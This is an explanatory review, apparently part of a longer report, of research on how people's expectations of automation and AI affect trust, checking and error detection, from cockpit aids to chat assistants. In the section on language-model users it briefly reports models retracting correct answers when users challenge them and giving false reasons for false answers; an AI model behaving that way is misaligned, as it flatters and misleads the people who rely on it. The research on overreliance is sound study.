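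*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes two parts of the perfect automation schema: high expectations of automation, and an all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire to measure the schema. The two parts correlated only weakly, and only the all-or-none belief predicted how far people's trust fell after errors. By contrast, research that included fighter pilots' views of an automatic collision-avoidance system linked high expectations to greater trust, but found no link between all-or-none beliefs and trust. The strength of these relationships is uncertain because responses to the original questionnaire's items were not very consistent with one another, and other researchers have since written a revised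 version.

Bayes' rule shows why the all-or-none belief would matter more. A second traveller might also forecast 90%, but because she thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant is always right about opening hours and a 20% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. One error rules out the first possibility, so her estimate falls to 50%. No later run of correct answers can restore it unless she changes her view of what assistants are like. Under the same rule, the first traveller's estimate, which also started at 90% but has a weight of 10, falls only to 82%.

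High expectations alone cannot produce such a collapse. When two people's estimates have the same weight, the person who started higher loses more after an error but still ends up higher. With a weight of 10, an estimate of 90% falls to 82%, while an estimate of 60% falls to 55%. Yet Madhavan and Wiegmann's participants followed the "expert" aid less than the "novice" after errors. For the optimist to end up below the pessimist like this, something besides the starting estimate must differ. The optimist might hold the estimate less firmly, hold an all-or-none belief, or react to the broken promise itself.

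Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. As Anthis and colleagues summarise it, even minor mistakes can put people off, and people penalise simple algorithms more harshly than human advisers. The harsher reaction has some basis, because a person can notice an error and do better next time, while a simple algorithm will repeat it whenever the same case comes up. But this only justifies expecting less of the algorithm, not switching to an adviser who makes more mistakes.

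Anthis and colleagues cite research in which people favoured algorithms over human judgment. They also note that reliance can depend on whether a task seems objective or subjective.

*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, most directly challenges the perfect automation schema. In an online experiment with simulated medical X-rays, participants received support from what they believed was an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again. Trust and perceived reliability were highest for the human expert, lower for the AI and lowest for the novice. Both fell after failures and recovered afterwards, and participants forgave all three advisers to the same extent.

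In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues use the title phrase to describe people trusting AI less than human experts, with trust in both falling and recovering in the same way. Whether people appear to expect more of AI than of humans depends on which human the AI is compared with, because they expected more of the AI than of a novice but less than of an expert.

The task also matters. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports that the perfect automation schema did not hold in a real-life application where AI had recently been introduced. The researchers then used a task closer to the visual searches in which others had found the schema, and varied it further to see what made the difference. Spotting a soldier in a photograph has a definite right answer, but many tasks people now give to AI do not. Users may not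 expect perfection when they aren't sure what a perfect answer would be.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers the schema, in which people expect automation to be perfect, as a possible reason why they often underestimate imperfect automation. But people who start with too low an estimate and update it slowly would also underestimate the automation. In Barg-Walkow and Rogers' study, participants who had been told that their 75% accurate aid was only 60% reliable still underestimated it after four days, and they are very unlikely to have expected perfection. Testing poor systems would distinguish the two explanations. People who start with too high an estimate and update slowly should overestimate a poor system, while people who expect perfection and feel let down should underestimate it.

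### Errors on easy and hard tasks

If surprise drives people's reactions, an error on an easy task should lower their opinion of an AI more than an error on a hard one. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Andrea Papenmeier and others in which people judged a model less accurate when it erred on items described as "easy" than when it erred on items described as "difficult" or "impossible". Dreyfuss and Raux found the same pattern in people's forecasts of success on mathematics problems. Anthis and colleagues wanted to know whether such errors also make people less willing to use a tool.

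In the bidding experiment described in the first section, participants saw an AI tool make one, three or five errors in ten diagrams. The errors were on the simplest diagrams for a randomly chosen half of the participants and on the most complex for the rest. Participants predicted whether each attempt would succeed, earning 10 cents for each correct prediction, and then saw a summary of the results before they bid.

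The average bid was only 6 cents lower after five errors in ten diagrams than after one. That corresponds to a drop of 12 percentage points in the chance of winning 50 cents, although the tool's success rate was 40 points lower. Under the Bayesian formula, if two people start with the same belief and one sees nine successes in ten results while the other sees five, their estimates should differ by 4/(n₀ + 10). This difference equals 0.12 when n₀ is about 23, so participants bid as though their earlier opinion of the tool carried as much weight as 23 diagrams, more than twice as many as they had just watched.

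That calculation treats bids as forecasts, but they were not exactly forecasts. People who had seen few errors could have bid less because they doubted their own prompting or disliked gambling, which would have narrowed the gap. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since participants had seen a summary of the error rate just beforehand.

The difficulty of the failed diagrams made little difference. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. However, the experiment doesn't rule out an effect that matters, because within the margin of error, errors on easy diagrams could lower bids by about 3 cents more than errors on hard ones. Two additional errors lowered bids by as much.

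The pattern of errors may also have helped some participants. Someone who sees a tool fail on simple diagrams and succeed on complex ones can learn when to use it. They might then bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, leaving their average bid unchanged. Anthis and colleagues similarly argue that people may accept a tool whose strengths differ from a human's if they can see what those strengths are. To test this, they propose varying how easy the error pattern is to notice.

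Anthis and colleagues found signs that easy errors affected opinions. On a questionnaire about AI's usefulness, given before and after the experiment, easy errors had a worse effect than hard ones. This evidence is borderline because the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores any effect in the opposite direction. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five easy errors also led to lower bids than five hard ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They suggest that people with weaker expectations of AI are more open to surprise.

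### How slow updating can look like sudden rejection

Some of the conflict between slow updating and algorithm aversion comes from measuring different things. Biswas and colleagues measured estimates, which can change by a point or two, whereas someone who must choose between an adviser and their own judgment either switches or doesn't. Suppose a user would be right 85% of the time without help and begins with the estimate of 90% and weight of 10 used above. If they update at half the Bayesian rate, one error lowers the estimate to about 86%, and they keep using the assistant. A second error lowers it to between 82% and 83%, and they stop, although their estimate has fallen by less than 8 points in total.

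Users who stop relying on an AI can then keep their low opinion of it permanently. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people saw the AI's answers even when they had answered themselves, so a user who had given up on it could see it succeed and start relying on it again. But someone who stops using an assistant at home sees no more of its answers. An observer would be unable to tell whether that person slightly underestimated the assistant or completely refused to believe in it.

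The studies also use different standards of comparison. Biswas and colleagues compared people with Bayes' rule, while research on algorithm aversion compares reactions to a machine with reactions to a person. People could react less to a machine's error than Bayes' rule requires and still react more than they would to a person's error. Rieger and colleagues come closest to resolving this difference, because they used the same task and the same measures of trust, behaviour and perceived reliability for every adviser. They found no difference in forgiveness, which suggests that people are not always harsher towards machines. However, they did not compare participants' estimates with Bayes' rule, so participants could have been too harsh or too lenient towards all three advisers.

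Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that the severity and timing of errors also affect people's willingness to rely on an image classifier. The formula at the start of this section counts every error as zero, regardless of severity, which is right for forecasting how often a system will succeed. But a user who decides against a system after one dangerous mistake may be responding to the harm it could do, without expecting it to err any more often than before.

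The visibility of errors and successes may matter most outside the laboratory. Biswas and colleagues showed participants every success and error. In ordinary use, people often notice failures because they cause trouble, but overlook correct answers. Suppose an assistant gets 90 answers out of 100 right, and a user notices all 10 errors but only 30 of the successes. Based on those 40 answers, the user would estimate its accuracy at 75%. Errors that are hard to see distort the estimate upward instead. A user with an estimate of 90% and a weight of 10 who takes a wrong answer for a right one will raise the estimate to 91% when it should have fallen to 82%.

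## How high expectations reduce checking and error detection

Users can catch wrong answers by checking them before acting, but checking takes time, and the fewer errors users expect, the less checking seems worthwhile.

### When a check is worth making

Let p be the error rate the user believes in, d the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss the user avoids by finding it, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

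p × d × L > c

Suppose a wrong opening time from an AI wastes 100 minutes, and looking up the right one takes 5 minutes and always reveals the error (d = 1). A traveller who believes that 2% of the AI's answers are wrong expects a 5-minute check to save her only 2 minutes, so she skips it. If 10% are actually wrong, a check would save 10 minutes on average, so each one she skips leaves her an average of 5 minutes worse off.

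The traveller is complacent in the sense defined earlier, because she checks less than the real error rate warrants. But she is acting sensibly on what she believes, and accurate information about the assistant would make her check more. The same information wouldn't change how much someone checks if they already believe that 10% of the answers are wrong and still don't check.

The break-even error rate is c/(d × L), or 5% in this example. A change in expectations should affect checking only if it moves the expected error rate from one side of the break-even rate to the other. Someone who hears that the assistant is 99% accurate should skip the check, and so should someone who hears 96%. This may be one reason Barg-Walkow and Rogers found so little difference in use among people who heard that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. If the break-even error rate in their task was below 10% or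 above 40%, all three groups should have behaved alike.

The formula leaves out what a user learns about the system by checking. Suppose the traveller thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant errs 1% of the time and a 20% chance that it errs 10% of the time. Her average estimate is 2.8%, so under the formula she should skip checking. But if she plans to ask 1,000 questions and the true rate is 10%, she will lose 5,000 more minutes by never checking than by always checking. Checking the first 50 answers takes only 250 minutes and would usually show which rate is right. Early checks are therefore worth more than the formula implies, and users who start out confident are the most likely to skip them.

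### How a mistaken belief sustains itself

Let a be the system's true accuracy and v the share of outputs the user checks. If the user counts every unchecked output as correct, then

perceived accuracy = 1 − (1 − a) × v × d

An assistant with accuracy a = 0.90 gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. A user who checks 20% of answers (v = 0.20) and recognises 80% of the errors they check (d = 0.80) will check 20 of those wrong answers and recognise 16. The assistant therefore appears to have been right 984 times, an accuracy of 98.4%. The apparent error rate of 1.6% is well below the break-even rate for checking, which is 6.25% when d = 0.80, so the user concludes that even this much checking is a waste of time. If they cut it to one answer in twenty, perceived accuracy rises to 99.6%.

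A user who counted only the 200 checked answers would find 16 errors, an error rate of 8%, and would instead conclude from the same evidence that checking is worthwhile.

Several of this illustration's assumptions often fail. It assumes that the user checks answers at random, but people may pick out those that look suspicious and so find more errors per check. It also assumes that the user never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one, and that errors never surface later. A user who arrives at a closed museum will probably notice the error, though an error in a background fact or a line of rarely used code may not surface for years. If half of the 84 unrecognised errors surfaced, perceived accuracy would still be 94.2%, just high enough to make checking seem not worthwhile.

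### Not looking, and looking without seeing

The discussion so far has treated checking as a decision a person makes about each output. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and explained both largely by attention. It found that complacency arises when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

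On this account, a person can miss contrary evidence by never looking at it, which lowers v in the formula above, or by looking at it without taking it in, which lowers d. For example, the traveller might open the museum's website and glance at the table of hours without registering that Monday is marked "closed". She will remember having checked, so she will count the wrong answer as a confirmed success.

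Inattention can also make checking pointless. If d falls to 0.4, checking an assistant that errs 10% of the time takes 5 minutes but saves only 4 on average. The traveller would be right to give up such checks, although careful ones would still be worthwhile. People may also notice the contrary evidence but trust the machine over it, in which case more attention would not help.

Expectations could plausibly affect what people take in. Mayer and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment by Nancy Cantor and Walter Mischel, who told participants to expect statements about either extraverts or introverts and then had them read ten statements. Those who expected extraverts were later more confident that they had seen extraverted traits that had never appeared. But the experiment tested memory for descriptions of people, which is a different task from looking for factual mistakes.

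### Steady performance and the first failure

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the experiment that established complacency in the laboratory, varied how an automated routine performed rather than how it was described. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simulated flight. They steered by hand and managed fuel while the routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or a low level for some participants and alternated between high and low every 10 minutes for others.

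After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability alternated. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

The second result fits the checking formula. Someone with no other task loses nothing by watching, so c is close to zero and even a small expected error rate is reason enough to check. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often rely on automation they know is flawed because it saves effort for other tasks. High expectations should therefore do the most harm to busy people.

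The difference between constant and alternating reliability is harder to explain by expected accuracy alone, because the constant condition included people whose routine was unreliable throughout and who had good reason to keep watching. Perhaps people stop paying attention to a steady system, good or bad, but keep checking one that changes every 10 minutes. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation, built from simple learning units, that reproduces the decline in monitoring and the benefit of varying reliability. Learning from experience could therefore be enough to produce the pattern, though people may arrive at it differently.

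Other experiments do find that accuracy matters. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites one in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. It also cites work in which people who trusted automation more monitored it less effectively.

In 1997, Sherry Chappell tested how a system's perfect record affects people's ability to detect its later failures. As Mayer and colleagues describe the experiment, one group used a system that never failed for a day, while another group had no experience of it. The next day, both groups used a version that was right 90% of the time. Fewer people in the group that had used the perfect system detected the first failures.

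This comes closer than the flight simulation to showing the effect of expectations, because both groups used the same system on the test day. But Mayer and colleagues call it indirect evidence, and a day's practice changes more than expectations. The experienced group may also have formed a habit of looking elsewhere, which could have persisted however accurate they believed the system was.

A user who learns correctly from experience can also miss a first failure. By the Bayesian rule in the last section, a user whose initial estimate of 90% has a weight of 10 needs only ten successes in a row to bring the expected error rate down to 5%, the break-even rate in the first example. After 100 successes, it is 0.9%. The user is then most confident just before the first failure, and nothing in the record would have justified a check. For this reason, some trainers let users experience failures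 beforehand, as a later section describes.

### Following an aid against the instruments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay aligned with a moving target and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone.

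Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The unaided group's last figure, for the events where the aid gave the other group wrong directions, is calculated from its other scores.

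| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid announced nothing (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave wrong directions (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 among students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong directions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the right answer was on the screen.

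Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the results as a warning about modern cockpits. But students with the aid did better overall, because they got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about 6 more of the others wrong. The aid would do net harm only if a mistake on one of the others were more than 1.8 times as bad as a mistake on an ordinary event. That could easily be true in an aircraft, where following a wrong instruction may be far worse than reporting a position late.

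Afterwards, the students estimated that the aid had announced 81% of events and given correct directions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the self-sustaining belief described above. The students had resisted only about two wrong directions in 100 events, so if they had counted everything else as correct, they would have put the aid's accuracy at about 98%. The warning at the start may have lowered their estimates, or they may have recognised some errors just after pressing the button. Either way, they underestimated the aid and still followed most of its wrong directions, so high expectations can't be the whole cause.

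Differences between students fit the usual theory better. Those who thought the aid had given more wrong directions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44) and missed fewer unannounced events (−0.35). Skitka's summary describes the opposite relationship, but the correlations are negative. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the tasks followed more wrong directions (0.66). The students answered these questions only at the end, so those who checked more may simply have discovered more errors.

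In another experiment, Skitka tried several ways to make people check. The 144 participants worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's directions, others that they must, and others also learned about the two kinds of error that people make with such aids. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every direction.

Neither these measures nor having a second person detectably reduced the number of unannounced events that participants missed. Only learning about the errors reduced the number of wrong directions they followed, from an average of 3.8 out of six to 2.6. Participants who were ordered to verify everything followed an average of 3.3, which Skitka could not distinguish from 3.8. They may have ignored the order, or glanced at the gauges without taking in the readings. Either explanation is possible because the experiment counted responses, not glances.

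### When errors are rare

People miss rare targets even when they have no machine to trust. Much of the evidence comes from studies of airport screeners and radiologists, who search for targets that are almost never there. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, whereas a typical laboratory search has a target in half of the images.

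*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards, and that most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

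Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that when targets are rare, people mostly keep their ability to tell them from other things but change how much evidence they want before reporting one. They may also stop searching sooner. Similarly, someone who expects few mistakes in an AI's answer may stop looking for them after the first paragraph.

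Demanding more evidence when targets are rare can be reasonable. In signal detection theory, an ideal reviewer flags an output when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by more than

(1 − p)/p × F/M

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed error. The table applies this rule to a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5, the same as Ruth's in the first section.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors missed if F = M | Errors missed if M = 9F |
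|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 2% |
| 10% | 36% | 11% |
| 1% | 72% | 39% |

As errors become rarer, even an ideal reviewer misses a larger share of them, though fewer in total. Suppose missing an error and flagging a correct output are equally harmful. In 10,000 outputs, the reviewer would miss about 530 of the 5,000 errors if half the outputs were wrong, and about 70 of the 100 errors if 1% were wrong. Reviewing this way is dangerous when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

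It is uncertain how strongly this applies to AI users, because the effect depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying immature blood cells in which people were more reluctant to report rarer targets, but only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Few users of an assistant get such feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead widened their idea of the target as it became rarer. Similarly, a reviewer who no longer finds factual errors might start flagging clumsy sentences.

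Caruso and colleagues argue that feedback works by changing how often people expect targets to appear. The low-prevalence effect is therefore partly an effect of expectations, although it doesn't involve trust in a machine. If that carries over to AI, telling reviewers that a system is 99% accurate could make them demand more evidence before they flag an output, even if they don't trust the system and its error rate hasn't changed.

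The rarity of unprompted events may also explain some of the additional misses that Skitka attributes to the aid. The unaided students had to notice all 100 events themselves, while the aided students had to notice only six without a prompt. An experimenter could separate the effect of rarity from that of the aid by adding an unaided group that faces only six events in the same amount of time.

### Whether a missed error shows complacency

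There is a long-standing objection to calling any of this complacency. Complacency means checking too little, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have often measured only whether a person missed a failure or responded too slowly. A person can miss errors without checking too little. In the first example, a traveller whose assistant actually errs 2% of the time should skip every 5-minute check, because skipping saves her an average of 3 minutes per answer even though she misses every error.

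Alberdi and colleagues (2009) also argue that "complacency" often seems the natural explanation when the real causes are more complex. In their view, how a person uses a computer's help depends on the case, the person's skill and the computer's design, and these factors can affect one another. For instance, a radiologist might look carefully and still miss a tumour that the software failed to mark, because the image was ambiguous.

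In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, participants whose automation alternated in reliability caught more failures than those whose automation was constant, although both groups had the same instruments and competing tasks. This shows that closer monitoring was possible, but not that it was worth the effort, because nobody had specified how much a missed malfunction or poor steering mattered. Skitka's experiment didn't specify this kind of thing either, but its students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew to be right, and it is hard to believe that wasn't worth the effort.

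Counting checks directly gives stronger evidence. In the tractor simulation by Mayer and colleagues, people who had heard a favourable description of the aid checked it far less often than those who had heard an unfavourable one. Both groups had the same aid and task, so at most one group can have checked at close to the optimal rate. The counts don't show which group that was, if either, and they come from very few people.

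A conclusive experiment would set the payoffs, for example by deducting 5 points for each check and 100 for each error participants let through, and ask them to estimate the error rate each time before deciding whether to check. The researcher could then calculate how often a person should check given the true error rate and given their own estimate. People who check as often as their estimate warrants, but less often than the true rate warrants, need better information about the system. Those who check less often than even their own estimate warrants, as Skitka's students may have done, would need something else, such as fewer competing tasks or a display that makes contradictions harder to overlook.

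## What studies of language-model users show about over-reliance

The students in Skitka's study could check their automated aid against a gauge that was always right. People using a chat assistant rarely have such a reliable reference at hand, and nothing alerts them when the model makes a mistake. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, note that correct answers and hallucinations (plausible but false answers) can be equally fluent, confident and coherent.

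Long answers are also harder to check. Suppose an assistant writes an itinerary containing 20 separate facts, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. There is an 88% chance that at least one is wrong, and checking them all at 5 minutes each would take 100 minutes.

Asking the assistant whether it is sure doesn't help much. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, cite research in which models retracted correct answers when users challenged them, so a retraction doesn't prove that the original answer was wrong. A model can also give false reasons for a false answer. Because one assistant handles many kinds of task, a user's opinion of it from one task can affect reliance on it for another, as happened in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

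Researchers have often shown that users accept wrong answers from language models. But few of them asked users beforehand what they expected, so researchers often assume that high expectations are a cause without having measured them.

### Planted errors in medical cases

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) alongside conventional resources. A randomly chosen half of the physicians received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases, while the other half received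 unaltered recommendations.

Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with planted errors averaged 73.3% and the group without averaged 84.9%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time with planted errors and 90.5% without. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

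The size of the effect is uncertain. The unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would have a margin of error of about ±6 points if each diagnosis had come from a different physician, but each physician diagnosed several cases, so the real margin may be larger.

The averages also understate the harm done by each planted error, because three of the cases had none. If the two groups did equally well on those three, then in the other three the planted errors lowered the average score by about 23 points and the share of correct leading diagnoses by about 29 points, to about 60%.

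The trial randomly assigned which physicians received flawed recommendations, so the two groups should have had similar expectations of ChatGPT. It showed that wrong advice harmed the work of physicians with some training in evaluating it, but it did not show that those with higher expectations were misled more. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, describes automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions. The researchers inferred this tendency from the gap in scores between physicians given flawed AI advice and those given error-free advice. But that gap would appear whenever bad advice is less useful than good advice, whoever gave it. In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from people misleads in the same way. A low score also doesn't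 show that a physician skipped searching for evidence themselves, because they may have considered the case carefully and found the false reasoning persuasive.

An additional control group could show whether the effect is specific to AI. These physicians would receive identical recommendations but would read that an experienced colleague had written them. Half would get the planted errors. If the errors lowered scores by about 12 points in this group too, the effect would not be specific to AI. If they lowered scores by only 5 points, the remaining 7 would come from believing that the advice came from a machine. This design would also manipulate expectations, since the groups would differ only in what they believed about the source.

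The copied recommendations would still have ChatGPT's fluent style. Researchers would need another group that received wrong advice in a real physician's words to test whether the style itself misleads, and a group that received no advice to test whether a flawed assistant is worse than none. The comparison with no assistant is practical, because *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes an earlier trial that compared AI access with conventional resources alone among 60 physicians trained to use LLMs.

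Whether a physician would have believed the same mistake from a colleague matters for preventing such errors, although it makes no difference to the patient. Lowering physicians' expectations of AI would do little if they were responding to the content of the advice rather than its source.

### Trust reported after the task

In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) gave 432 undergraduates 14 short pieces of Python code and asked what each would output. For every problem, a chatbot recommended an answer and explained its reasoning, and students could ask it follow-up questions. Eight of the recommendations were correct and six contained deliberate errors.

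Eight of the chatbot's 14 recommendations were correct. Students rejected only 2% of the correct recommendations but accepted 86% of the wrong ones, so they relied on the chatbot appropriately in 62% of their decisions. If they had accepted every recommendation, the figure would have been 57%, so their own judgment improved it by less than 5 percentage points.

Those acceptance rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9 and a response bias (c) of about −1.5, a very strong lean towards accepting. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people leaned towards rejecting the AI's advice, with a bias of about +0.6. The explanations may account for part of the difference, because tracing a program and finding the flaw in a plausible account of it takes effort. The pooled datasets also covered other kinds of tasks and other people.

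After the task, students rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7. Those who trusted it more had relied on it less appropriately (a correlation of −0.42). Each extra point of trust was associated with a 3.65-point lower score for appropriate reliance. Each of the 14 decisions was worth about 7 points, so two extra points of trust correspond to roughly one more mistake.

Pitts and colleagues measured students' trust in the chatbot only at the end, and they didn't measure or manipulate what students expected of it at the start. Their data therefore can't show whether trust led students to stop checking or whether catching the chatbot's errors led students to trust it less.

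The result also depends on how often the chatbot was wrong. In this study, 43% of its recommendations were wrong, so suspicion helped. If it had been right on 13 of the 14 problems, a student who accepted every recommendation would have scored 93%, and trusting students might have done better than suspicious ones.

Pitts and colleagues then tested whether the link between trust and appropriate reliance differed among students. Before the task, students had rated their AI literacy (their understanding of AI systems and their limitations) and their need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking). Neither trait predicted appropriate reliance by itself, but the link with trust was stronger among students who scored high on either one. The table shows how many points lower appropriate reliance was for each additional standard deviation of trust.

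| | Low on the trait | Average | High on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Need for cognition | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

Here "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average. Pitts and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable and reflective students evaluate advice more selectively when they are wary of the system, but lose this advantage once they trust it. Because of when the trust question was asked, the result could also mean that these students are better at lowering their trust after they notice an error. If so, their final ratings would more closely reflect how many errors they had caught.

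The evidence that these traits matter is fairly weak. Pitts and colleagues tested four traits, and the p-values for these two were 0.014 and 0.040. A standard correction for four tests would require a value below 0.0125.

### Confidence reported before the task

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured users' expectations before they decided whether to use the AI's advice. In early 2024, the researchers asked 200 US adults to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before planning each event, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in their own planning and in the AI's information. They could then request a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance and use as much of it as they liked. The participant with the most complete plan for each event won $10.

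Participants requested the AI's plan for 81% of events. The odds of a request were about five times as high when a participant's confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher, and about one-fifth as high when their confidence in themselves was one standard deviation higher.

Participants' confidence in the AI predicted whether they asked for help far better than it predicted how much of the AI's plan they kept. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance by how similar each participant's plan was to the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each additional standard deviation of confidence was associated with only a 0.02 increase in similarity, although 53% of the plans submitted after a request were more than 80% similar to the AI's. Confidence may have predicted similarity less well partly because the most sceptical participants had often not asked for help and so were not included in the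 comparison.

The researchers had also removed one important step from each AI plan to see whether participants would add it. People who requested the plan included the missing step 15% of the time, compared with 30% for people who planned alone. Their earlier confidence in the AI did not predict whether they included it.

Those who asked for help may have been worse planners to begin with, so Colombatto and colleagues ran a second experiment with 300 new people, whom they randomly assigned to see or not see the AI's plans. They also removed two more steps. Participants who saw an AI plan included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for those who did not. Confidence in the AI again made no detectable difference, but participants who were more confident in their own planning included more of the missing steps.

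These experiments come closest to testing whether high expectations make users of language models check less. They found no such effect, but this is not strong evidence against one, because so few people supplied the missing steps that a difference would have been hard to detect. A missing step is also harder to catch than a false statement, because the reader has no claim to look up. Whatever they expect of the AI, people reading a finished plan may never think about what it lacks, which would fit the attentional account of complacency.

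The AI's plans still helped overall. In the second experiment, participants who saw an AI plan included 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for those who didn't. However, GPT-4 scored the plans and may have favoured those that resembled its own writing.

Seeing a plan also raised people's confidence in the AI's information for that event, although nobody had told them how good the plan was and it was incomplete. But before the final event, people who had seen two AI plans were not detectably more confident in the AI than people who had seen none.

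The two groups' average self-confidence was the same after planning. The advice only weakened the link between participants' self-confidence before and after planning. Colombatto and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the advice also raised participants' confidence in themselves.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues' survey of knowledge workers, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), found a clearer link between confidence and scrutiny. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the workers surveyed used generative AI at least weekly and may have had more practice at checking it.

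The survey relied on people's own accounts of their thinking and did not record expectations before use. A worker who remembers a task the AI did well might report high confidence and little scrutiny, even if the good result produced the confidence.

### Doubting, checking and relying

Someone who uses a wrong answer may never have doubted it, may have doubted it without checking, or may have checked without finding the error. Blanchard and colleagues argue that researchers often fail to separate these possibilities. They reviewed studies relevant to "organization-backed" AI advisers, such as an airline's customer-service chatbot or an employer's medical assistant. Of the 18 studies they list, all examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined scepticism.

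An organisation's name may raise expectations of its chatbot. Customers might reasonably assume that an airline has checked what its chatbot tells them about the airline's policies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The customer could have found the mistake by checking the chatbot's answer against the rest of the site, but may have had no reason to think this was necessary.

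It is unknown whether a company's name makes users check less. Blanchard and colleagues found very little research on advisers of this kind, and most of the studies they reviewed concerned search tools, quizzes or simulated advice. Chen and colleagues found with their companion video that a more favourable view of a system doesn't always change behaviour.

No study in the review tested whether people check more carefully the types of content in which errors are more likely or more dangerous. Studies of medical answers, for instance, did not compare them with answers on a less risky subject. People may well check a drug dose more carefully than a film recommendation, but the review has no data on how much more.

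People can also get poor results from a good model for reasons other than over-reliance. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 1,298 people used language models to work out what was wrong with patients in ten medical scenarios. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone, but people using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. Users would have done far better by accepting the answers the models gave when tested alone, so the problem must have been partly in how people and models communicated.

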